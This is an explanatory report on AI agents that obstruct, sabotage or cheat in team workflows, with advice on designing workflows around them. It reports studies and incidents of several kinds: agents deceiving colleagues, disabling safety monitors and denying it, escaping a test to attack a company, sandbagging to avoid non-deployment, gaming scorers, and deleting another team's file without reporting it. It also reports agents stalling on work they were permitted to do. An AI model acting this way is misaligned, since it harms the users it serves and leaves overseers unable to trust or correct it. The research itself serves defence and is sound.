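The smallest model failed most problems anyway, and telling it to sabotage them made no difference. The largest model hid bugs well, and without a fixer the saboteur spoiled 88 problems that the honest team had solved. But the model also found and repaired bugs well, so adding a fixer reduced that number to one. Results for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, were similar but less complete. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the saboteur cut the share of solved problems from 84 to 60 percent, and the reviewer and fixer brought it back to 81 percent.

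McAllister and colleagues conclude that linear teams had looked weak because they lacked a correction stage, not because of their shape. The evidence is good because they kept the team linear and added only that stage. But the stage gives the team a second attempt at only one step and leaves the others as exposed as before. The fixer works last and nobody checks its code, so a faulty fixer could do as much damage as the faulty engineer did in the basic version. The researchers did not test this, since they made only the engineer faulty.

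They also examined 19 cases in which sabotage by the larger models got past the correction stage. In seven, the reviewer read the faulty code without running it and approved it. In one of these, it reported a correct test result that the code could not have produced. In another 11, the reviewer reported a fault, but the fixer's version still failed. In the last case, the reviewer found the bug and recommended testing the corrected code until the status was "NO_ISSUES". The software running the team searched the report for that phrase, found it and skipped the fixer. A saboteur who knew this rule could have used the phrase on purpose.

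The problems were short and self-contained, and a bug in a large existing codebase would be harder to find. The saboteur's instructions never changed, so it could not learn which bugs the reviewer missed. The instructions also told the engineer that the bugs would help test the reviewers, so a model that would refuse real sabotage might still have complied. For McAllister and colleagues, the most pressing open question is whether fixers will still keep up with saboteurs when the models have more than 100 billion parameters.

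### Whom agents listen to, and how critically

Agents in larger teams often discuss a question for several rounds and then vote. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the agents in such teams should be connected. They gave every agent the same chance of producing a random answer in each round and raised that chance in steps from 0 to 100 percent. They then calculated how much of its error-free accuracy a team kept on average.

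Teams with more agents and more links between them generally kept more of their accuracy. With ten agents and ten links, the researchers' method gave every agent the same number of links. A rival method connected several agents to one hub and left others isolated, and its team did worse. Both this result and Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchies did best suggest that a team is fragile when everyone depends on a single agent's answer, though the two may seem to contradict each other.

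The agents' instructions seemed to matter more than their connections. On math problems, again with ten agents and ten links, teams kept 49 percent of their error-free accuracy with a method that changed only the connections, 79 percent with one that improved the instructions and used random connections, and 81 percent with one that changed both. The instructions in the combined method told agents to evaluate their colleagues' answers critically and watch for misleading information.

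A team of agents can tolerate random errors more easily than deliberate obstruction. If agents fail independently, their wrong answers usually differ, so the right answer can still win a vote. A saboteur can repeat the same wrong answer in every round and argue for it.

### Checking answers instead of counting votes

Zheng and colleagues tested teams of language models that seemed to do far better than the Byzantine generals, who need at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. They treated six of seven agents as malicious and had all seven exchange answers to grade-school math problems. When every agent could talk to every other, the exchange raised the share of agents with the right answer from 63 percent to 81 percent.

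This is possible because agents can check a math answer. Suppose seven agents look for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 91. Six say there are none, and one says 7 and 13. A vote would produce the wrong answer, but anyone who multiplies 7 by 13 can see that the lone agent is right. The generals need so many members because they cannot check what the commander really ordered.

The "malicious" agents were also not trying to mislead anyone. They answered as well as they could, but they ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. At the start, 63 percent of the seven agents' answers were correct. The honest agent could account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right more than half the time. Unlike a real saboteur, they were also willing to correct their mistakes.

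Zheng and colleagues arranged the agents in a star, in which the outer agents could talk only to the one in the center. On questions that tested judgment about safety, 94 percent of the final answers were right when the stronger agent was in the center, compared with 34 percent when a weaker agent was there.

Lee and colleagues tested a team of six honest agents, two of which ran on a weaker model, and one adversary that falsely claimed complete confidence. The team answered 30 commonsense questions. With Zheng and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to confident agents, the share of right answers fell from 69 to 14 percent during the discussion when all the agents were connected. In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores the other agents' answers, discards some of the lowest-scoring ones and then revises its own. With this method, the share of right answers stayed at about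 70 percent.

The method kept the adversary from doing much harm, but the discussion barely improved the team's answers. Seven agents that discuss a question for three rounds also need 49 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each answers once. The method protects the team only if the agents can recognize a bad answer, which is harder when the adversary explains it well.

### When the auditor is the saboteur

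*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, published in the Substack newsletter *Computational Philosopher*, describes a small exploratory test. Six agents, all running on the same OpenAI coding model, had to simulate three families of random networks and write a scientific report about them. One agent coordinated the work and assigned the others their roles at random. Three led the simulations, one analyzed the results and one audited everyone's work.

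In six of the eleven runs, one agent had secret instructions to distort the study. It was told, for example, to remove outliers on only one side and to describe strong effects as "modest variation". The agent refused direct requests to commit scientific fraud, so the experimenter presented the distortions as scientific standards and told the agent to be suspicious of its colleagues. It therefore behaved more like a sincere colleague with bad ideas than like someone who wanted the study to fail.

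The outcome depended on the saboteur's role. In one run, the saboteur led a simulation, and the auditor found the distortion by reading the code. The coordinator repeatedly ordered the saboteur to remove the distortion. The saboteur refused, so the team submitted the study without the simulation's results, losing a third of the study. In another run, the coordinator wrote a program to undo the saboteur's changes, and the saboteur wrote one to restore them.

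As the analyst, the saboteur left the raw data alone and distorted the calculations based on them. The auditor objected that one calculation was undocumented. The saboteur documented it, and the auditor checked that the numbers were consistent and approved it without asking whether the calculation made sense. In these runs, auditors generally paid more attention to documentation than to substance. The experimenter thinks this probably reflects the auditor's instructions.

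The saboteur did the most damage when it was the auditor. It used its authority to insert faulty calculations into all the main simulation programs. Its colleagues removed them, but it repeatedly put them back, and the final data were corrupt.

The test had six sabotage runs spread over several roles, so it can't show reliably which role is most dangerous. It also let the auditor both judge and change its colleagues' work. With read-only access to their files, the auditor could not have rewritten the programs, but it could still have approved bad data or rejected good data.

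### Agents that use up what the team shares

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that take too much rather than do bad work. Four agents shared a resource, such as fish in a lake, that recovered if they took only a moderate amount. In each of up to 12 rounds, they negotiated and then decided how much to take. One agent followed an uncooperative plan, such as lying about how much it would take, threatening the others or panic buying. Another model revised the plan after every round, so the uncooperative agent could adapt to the others.

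With GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the resource lasted all 12 rounds when every agent cooperated, but an average of 6.0 and 5.2 rounds, respectively, when one did not. The researchers report that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, but this was true only of these two models. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, the resource lasted only 8 rounds on average even when every agent cooperated, and with a small Mistral model it collapsed after one round with or without an uncooperative agent.

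One agent could do so much harm because nothing limited how much it took. Cooperative GPT agents took an average of 10 units each per round, while one greedy plan called for 25. Software that rejected requests for more than 10 units would have blocked that plan. A similar cap on each agent's requests could protect a team that shares a budget for computing time. The uncooperative agent often announced what it was doing, so many of these cases are closer to open selfishness than to obstruction.

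### Agents that prevent a decision

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), a group of agents only had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and none of them preferred any particular number. The discussion lasted up to 50 rounds and ended early if two thirds of the agents voted to stop. The honest agents succeeded if they all held the same number and one of them had proposed it at the start.

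Even when all the agents were honest, only 41.6 percent of runs succeeded. The larger of the two Qwen models tested succeeded in 75 percent of runs when its instructions did not mention saboteurs, and in 59 percent when they warned that there might be some. An honest group would have done better to skip discussion and adopt the lowest number anyone first proposed, which would have produced agreement after one round.

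When the researchers added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, the group succeeded much less often. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a wrong number, which is unsurprising because the saboteurs were instructed to prevent agreement. A single saboteur could not block the decision by voting, because the eight honest agents had more than the six votes needed to stop. It could only prevent agreement through what it proposed and said. The researchers tested only one kind of saboteur, and it could not send different messages to different agents.

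Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, tested delay more directly. A professor's agent had to arrange a meeting with several teaching assistants, each represented by an agent with access to their calendar. One teaching assistant's agent was a saboteur that answered promptly but always gave an excuse for why its assistant could not attend.

With three assistants in a group conversation, honest agents scheduled the meeting in 90 percent of runs. With the saboteur, they never succeeded when every agent used GPT-5.4, and they succeeded in 30 percent of runs when the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8. With five assistants, the saboteur cut the success rate from 60 to 10 percent in the GPT-5.4 teams and from 80 to 50 percent in the mixed teams.

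The instructions did not specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. The professor's agent running on GPT-5.4 often booked a time with those who were available, then canceled when the saboteur objected. The Claude agent often booked nothing while it waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead. In successful runs, the agent booked the meeting and then asked the professor whether to postpone it, so the meeting would take place unless the professor decided otherwise.

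Chugh and colleagues suggest specifying in advance how many people must attend a meeting and who may authorize a postponement, but they did not test this. The same rule would also leave out an honest assistant with a genuine scheduling conflict, so a team would have to decide which meetings can go ahead without someone.

The researchers also tested whether an agent could undo a settled arrangement with a lie. A student's or professor's agent claimed that another appointment had been canceled, and the receiving agent often gave up the appointment without checking. The lie worked in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4. It worked less often when one of them used Claude, but the researchers had refined the attack using GPT-5.4.

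An agent may also stall without being told to obstruct. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes an agent that had to approve or reject an urgent financial request. When its instructions made it liable for the outcome, it repeatedly ran the same compliance check and asked for another audit document instead of deciding. It took 13.3 turns on average, compared with 1.0 to 3.2 under other conditions, and acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stalling. This was a single agent in one scenario, but its behavior resembles that of an approver who asks for one more review of every file. The result also suggests that holding an agent accountable for mistakes but not for delay can encourage it to stall.

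### What most tests leave out

In most of these experiments, researchers plant wrong answers in tasks that they can score automatically. This measures lowered quality well, but a score for the final answer doesn't measure delay, so a program that passes its tests after forty rounds of argument gets the same score as one that passes after four.

None of the experiments measures needless escalation, in which an agent keeps asking people to make decisions it could make itself. Suppose an agent handles 100 license applications a day and five of them need a person's judgment. If it refers 30, and each takes ten minutes to review, people spend an extra four hours and ten minutes on them. Every decision could still be correct, so the agent would earn a perfect score in most of these tests.

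Researchers also seldom test an agent that reopens settled questions. The canceled meetings show that this can work, but a meeting is easy to rebook. Reopening decisions would do more damage on a long project, where changing an early one means redoing the work based on it.

Any test of these forms of obstruction needs an honest team for comparison, because ordinary agents do some of the same things. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 456 records of teamwork in which agents failed to exchange or respond to one another's reasoning effectively. In 186 of them, an agent contributed little or nothing useful, for example by repeating others or giving a blank answer. Only five involved agents that stubbornly refused to revise their positions. A faulty agent that quietly contributes nothing may therefore be much harder to tell from an ordinary agent than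 one that keeps reopening the same argument.

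## What AI agents have done in realistic tests and in use

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents obstructed one another without being instructed to.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

Researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program in a new programming language. They assigned each copy a different language and didn't tell it about the other copies. The agents worked for up to four hours.

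A mistake in the assignments led the agents to obstruct one another deliberately. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose, though each was following its own instructions. They then began disabling one another's work and protecting their own. Some also hid what they were doing, for example by making harmful code look as if it belonged to another agent.

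Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model and sorted the endings into three kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a way to stop. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so more capable models were not always more peaceful during a run.

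In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. This resembles open refusal and was probably the best available outcome, because only a person could say which of the three languages was wanted. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves with a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents gave up their users' assignments. One agent had looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favor its own language.

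Anthropic based the test on behavior it had seen in real use, but it made the conflict unavoidable and gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. The percentages therefore measure how each model handles such a conflict, not how often one would arise.

### A chief executive who made little difference

In a separate test, Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups organized themselves, some received a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive to assign work to the others. Neither the assigned teams nor the chief executive made much difference, and all the games were bad.

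This is weak evidence against hierarchy, because a good structure can make little difference to the results if no group can do the job. The agents also shared a goal, so the test can't show whether a chief executive would have stopped the fight over the programming languages.

The choice of model mattered more than how the group was structured. In groups of 80 agents building a game, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few became part of the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by not editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

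Agents can also halt work without any conflict. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each was just trying to get its own job done, but they asked for access as often as 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests produced only 117 accepted jobs. This was a common-cause failure, because copies of one model tend to react to a shortage in the same way.

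### The colleague who knows better

Anthropic also tested whether a group listens to a member with important information. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong one, and each agent also knew something the others did not. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

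A group that trusts every member can be deceived by one of them. In another test, an agent made decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Anthropic points out that making agents more skeptical in general would make a group harder to deceive but also more likely to ignore the one member who is right.

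### Teams that work around a refusal

An agent that objects to a task can be ignored in the same way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks to compare single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten of them, a consultancy had to write a business proposal for a situation based on a case in which US agencies had taken action against a company. In one, the proposal had to explain how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to program a system that recommends news and one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fake news attracted more views, and treating fewer patients saved money.

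On average, the teams did better on the business goals than single agents but followed their behavior specification less closely. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the proposals followed it with an "ethics score" from 1 to 7, assigned by a language model. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

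Some agents in the teams refused to take part. The others stopped emailing them and sent their own contributions to colleagues who were still working. The agent that wrote the final proposal collected material from several others, so it seldom produced a refusal.

A team with redundancy absorbs obstruction in the same way, by working around the member who has stopped. Here that member was objecting to a harmful plan, so the team worked around an objection that someone should have heard. When a single agent refuses to write the plan, the client has to reconsider, but a client who asks a team gets a finished proposal and may never learn that one member refused to work on it. German civil servants follow a procedure that sends an objection to a superior who must respond, whereas these agents objected to colleagues who were free to ignore them.

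Lost objections don't explain the whole 2.27 points, because in many cases nobody objected. In the transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents given narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did them without objecting. Reviewers were little help. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference.

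With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared on some of the tasks. The table shows how much higher single agents scored than teams, with all ethics scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

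Shen and colleagues did not find the same general gap in OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Varying the teams' size, roles and connections across 90 versions also had little effect. Hierarchical teams had done best in the planted-saboteur experiments, but those tasks had correct answers that a judge could recognize. A manager agent asked for a profitable plan may have no reason to favor an agent that objects to the plan.

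### What the developers' rules measure

The specification in this study was Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Shen and colleagues treated it as a minimum standard of ethical behavior and turned it into eight criteria, including dignity, non-discrimination and intellectual freedom. For the GPT models, they derived six criteria, including lawful conduct and privacy, from OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec. They caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trains its models to follow that document.

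None of these criteria measures how an agent objects. If one agent declines to write a plan for misleading voters and says why, and another writes a plan too vague to use, both could get a high ethics score because neither does harm. Only the first refuses openly, so a test of whether agents object openly would have to score the two differently.

### When a model does worse than it can

The second agent covertly underperforms. Studies of this behavior differ in how much the researchers did to induce it, so people often confuse their results.

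In the simplest kind of study, researchers instruct the model to perform badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI deception, describes a test in which a model was told to answer incorrectly whenever the right answer might reveal dangerous information. The model complied, though it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. This shows that a model can hide what it knows when told to, which matters if a dishonest operator gives the order, but it doesn't show that the model would do so on its own.

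In other studies, researchers provoke the behavior by giving the model a reason to do badly. The same review describes a test in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research, then told it they would not deploy it if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform, although nobody had told it to. An organization could create a similar conflict by accident, for example by telling an agent to finish a project and warning the agent that it will be replaced if costs rise.

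A model underperforms spontaneously if it holds back on ordinary work when nobody has asked it to or given it a reason. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites research from 2024 as evidence that some models scheme spontaneously, including by underperforming. Several generations of models have appeared since that research. Even a result from current models would depend on what counts as a reason, because almost any realistic task contains some pressure that a model might respond to.

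All three cases are hard to detect because a model that holds back can look like one that doesn't know the answer. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a method psychologists use to catch patients who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get about 25 right and almost never as few as 10. A person who gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

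When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose option E 31.8 percent of the time and option F 26.1 percent. An evaluator could notice such a pattern by shuffling the options, but a more capable model might spread its wrong answers evenly. Most office work isn't multiple choice, and an agent that deliberately writes a mediocre report leaves no such pattern.

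### Cheating is a different problem

Researchers have much more data on cheating, in which an agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents running on 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). That difference is far too large to be chance, but models with similar scores are hard to rank. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

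A cheating agent tries to make a task count as finished, while an obstructive agent hinders it. Both may hand over bad work that seems good. If an agent cheats because the test of its work is easy to fool, a better test makes honest work the easier way to pass, but an obstructive agent may respond to the same test by working more slowly or asking more questions. An agent that covertly underperforms also scores lower than it could, whereas cheating raises the score. A low cheating rate is therefore a good sign, but it does not show that a model won't obstruct.

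An agent that cheats can hinder other people's work even if it has nothing against them. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Agents may also take a shortcut without treating it as wrong. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, quotes a finding that 72 percent of cheating episodes contained an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning, which suggests that models often present cheating as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that cheated may therefore give a sincere-sounding "yes" when asked whether it followed the rules.

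### Agents that joined in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to cheat by deceiving the automatic scorer. The incident shows how agents can respond to misconduct by other agents.

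Some agents cited their peers' ongoing attacks as a reason to continue. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found no evidence as of August 26, 2026, that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. As a partial explanation, he suggests that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read the messages may have been unusually willing to join in. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents.

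OpenAI ran these tests under unusual conditions, with its monitoring switched off and models that were less likely to refuse requests related to hacking. An ordinary team of agents might behave better. But this case provides no evidence that an organization can rely on its agents to report one another, and the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study provide little.

### What incident reports leave out

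Incident reports show that something can happen, but not how often it does. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public collection, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. Those 25 cases could have come from ten thousand tasks or from a billion. The collection is also incomplete, because its compilers left out some of the cheating they had found in their own evaluations.

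For two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers tried to make a handful of AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven cases in detail and states that the study was not meant to estimate how often agents misbehave. One success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but experts looking for weaknesses will find them much more often than ordinary users would.

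Intent is even harder to establish. In several of these cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. This could have been a mistake, since the agent lacked a proper tool for deleting emails, but a saboteur could have sent the same report. Developers with full access to their own agents' records face the same problem. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs and that one had denied it. The company could not say whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

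Like CERT's cases of employee sabotage, these reports leave out whatever nobody noticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search its evaluation records for cheating and calls the results lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the cheating its search found, but says the search may have missed some. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and it concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case it contains. But a case in which an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to get into the collection.

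Slow or needlessly cautious work is the least likely to appear in a collection of reported incidents. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely acted on their own and kept asking people for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently. Each question takes the user only a few minutes to answer and may seem sensible, so few users would think to report it as an incident.

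## Designing a workflow in which some AI agents may obstruct

Nobody yet knows how often AI agents obstruct ordinary work, but organizations that use them have to design their workflows now. They can use what they have learned from long experience with difficult people where agents and people are alike.

### What carries over from people

Findings about how to arrange work carry over better than findings about motives, because people and agents differ in several ways.

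| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Slow, and employment law may limit it | Takes minutes, but a copy may have the same fault |
| Records | Documents and memories, often incomplete | Usually every message and action, but not every reason |
| Fear for pay, career or reputation | Restrains many people | No clear equivalent |
| Independence from colleagues | Different backgrounds, though a grievance can unite them | Copies of one model may all fail together |
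| Knowledge of past decisions | Years of experience | Only what the system stores and supplies |

Managers usually influence people with rewards and penalties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines how far the law and economics of human agents fit AI. It quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots maximize whatever their programmers tell them to and don't necessarily care about money. Programming agents to care about their own money could create the conflicts of interest that managers want to avoid. Penalties also can't supply the competence that AI agents often lack for unfamiliar tasks, whereas the problem with human agents is usually motivation.

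Agents react to threats in their instructions, though not always as a manager would like. The agent that kept asking for audit documents instead of deciding an urgent financial request did so when its instructions made it liable for the outcome. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that anyone realigning an agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

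Records of AI agents' work are fuller than records of people's work, but they still have gaps. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons. Each agent works from material its supervisor may not have read. People cannot easily predict a model's behaviour from its billions of parameters. The reasoning an agent shows may be incomplete, or may be an explanation it produced after the decision.

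Rauba and colleagues recommend the tools economists use when an employer can't observe an employee's effort. These tools combine rules that limit what can happen with payments that make some choices more attractive. The rules carry over to AI agents more easily than payments such as bonuses, which work only on an agent that wants them. For example, software can stop any agent from paying the same invoice twice.

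### When models make the same mistakes

A second agent is useful as a substitute or a checker only if it doesn't fail where the first one did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

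Voting doesn't remove errors that most voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time and often outvoted the correct ones.

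*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) votes. Nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that human panels judging the same kinds of sentences are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people's errors are also correlated, but less than the models' errors.

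Even these correlations can understate the risk that all the models fail together, because they compare only two models at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. The expected rate based on the correlations between pairs was 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

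A common recommendation is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much this can help. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

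Suppose two checkers each accept 10 percent of bad invoices. If their errors were independent, 1 percent of bad invoices would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2 percent do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 percent, but halving each checker's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0 percent. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one that differs more from the other checker.

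Those two correlations are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families when they read models' judgments from internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent when they read the same activity another way.

None of these studies measures obstruction. A fault from training would affect every copy of a model, but another company's model might not have it. Using models from different developers could therefore help more against obstruction than against unintentional error. Until someone tests this, a manager should not count two models as two independent checks.

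### Insiders, colleagues or software

Pistillo and colleagues want US agencies to extend their insider-risk programs to AI models. Official definitions of insider risk already include unwitting harm, so an agency could act without proving a model's intent. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", which leaves models out. Meanwhile, the US military has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users.

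Under the proposal, agencies would test each model in the circumstances where it will work, monitor it continuously, and limit the harm it could do if it got past both the tests and the monitoring. They would also decide in advance which behavior should lead them to revoke a model's access. Pistillo and colleagues cite human cases such as that of Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network. A city could prevent this by never letting one employee hold the only password, and the precaution works equally well for an agent.

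Other parts of insider-risk programs fit agents less well, so the proposal is more convincing about access than about investigating suspects. Investigators look for grievances, such as resentment over a demotion, that an agent would not have. A background check on a person may stay informative for years, but a check on a model can be outdated as soon as the model is updated. If an agent is obstructing work only because it is incompetent, a security inquiry wastes time that someone could spend giving it easier work.

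In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for learning from organizations. Firms and agent systems both have to divide tasks, control costs and recover from errors, and both need more resources for monitoring as they grow. They concede that a group of agents cannot simply copy a human organization, partly because agents don't play their assigned roles consistently in long exchanges. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues add that agents that each behave well can still exhaust a shared resource, so the group needs its own rules.

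The main objection is that job titles and chains of command solve human problems that agents may not have. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) warns of a "phantom bureaucracy". A human programmer who remembers why the team made earlier choices can push back against a contradictory order, but an agent without that memory cannot. The paper still accepts human-like structures where people interact with the system, because people need to understand it and know who is accountable.

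*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues against fixed roles because an agent can switch tasks without loss. In its tests, agents with bounded autonomy did best and agents with almost complete autonomy did worst, scoring 0.503 for quality compared with 0.724 in a pilot. These scores don't show which arrangement works best when an agent is obstructive. A fixed role may be worthwhile even if it lowers quality a little, because it limits what one agent can affect.

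Calling agents employees also affects the people who check their work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was presented as an employee, managers found 18 percent fewer errors and assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individual people. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports a similar shift in an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, though both accounts may describe the same research. A company can keep useful structures, such as appeals and separation of duties, without giving an agent a name and a place on the staff list.

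### An invoice workflow with ten agents

Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a month and divides the work among ten agents, which act in this order:

1. Register the invoice.
2. Read the supplier, amount and date.
3. Check the supplier's bank details.
4. Compare the invoice with the order.
5. Confirm that the goods arrived.
6. Assign the expense to an account.
7. Look for duplicates.
8. Settle discrepancies with the supplier.
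9. Approve the payment.
10. Schedule the payment.

Each of the ten steps takes a day, mostly because the agents wait for replies or the next batch, so an invoice takes ten days. Every step is a blocking point, since any agent can hold an invoice indefinitely.

The company can start by checking which steps have to wait for others. Steps 3 to 7 all use the information from step 2, so five agents can do them on the same day and the invoice takes six days instead of ten. All five must still finish, so any one of them can block the invoice.

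Step 2 is also dangerous because the later agents may see only the reading agent's summary. If that agent changes an amount, they all approve the wrong figure. Giving them the original invoice removes this shared source of error, but they then have more to read.

Some blocking points don't appear in the list of steps. One agent may hold the only password to the bank, control the list of approved suppliers or run the program that starts the next step. All ten agents may also share one connection to the accounting system, and a single agent could shut out the rest by sending thousands of requests. The company can give a second person the password, let only staff edit the supplier list and cap each agent's requests. A cap set too low would slow work at the end of the month, when most invoices arrive.

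### Time limits and substitutes

If the company keeps the original sequence and one agent takes five days, the invoice takes 14 days. If the company instead reassigns that agent's work after two days to a substitute that needs one day, the invoice takes 12 days.

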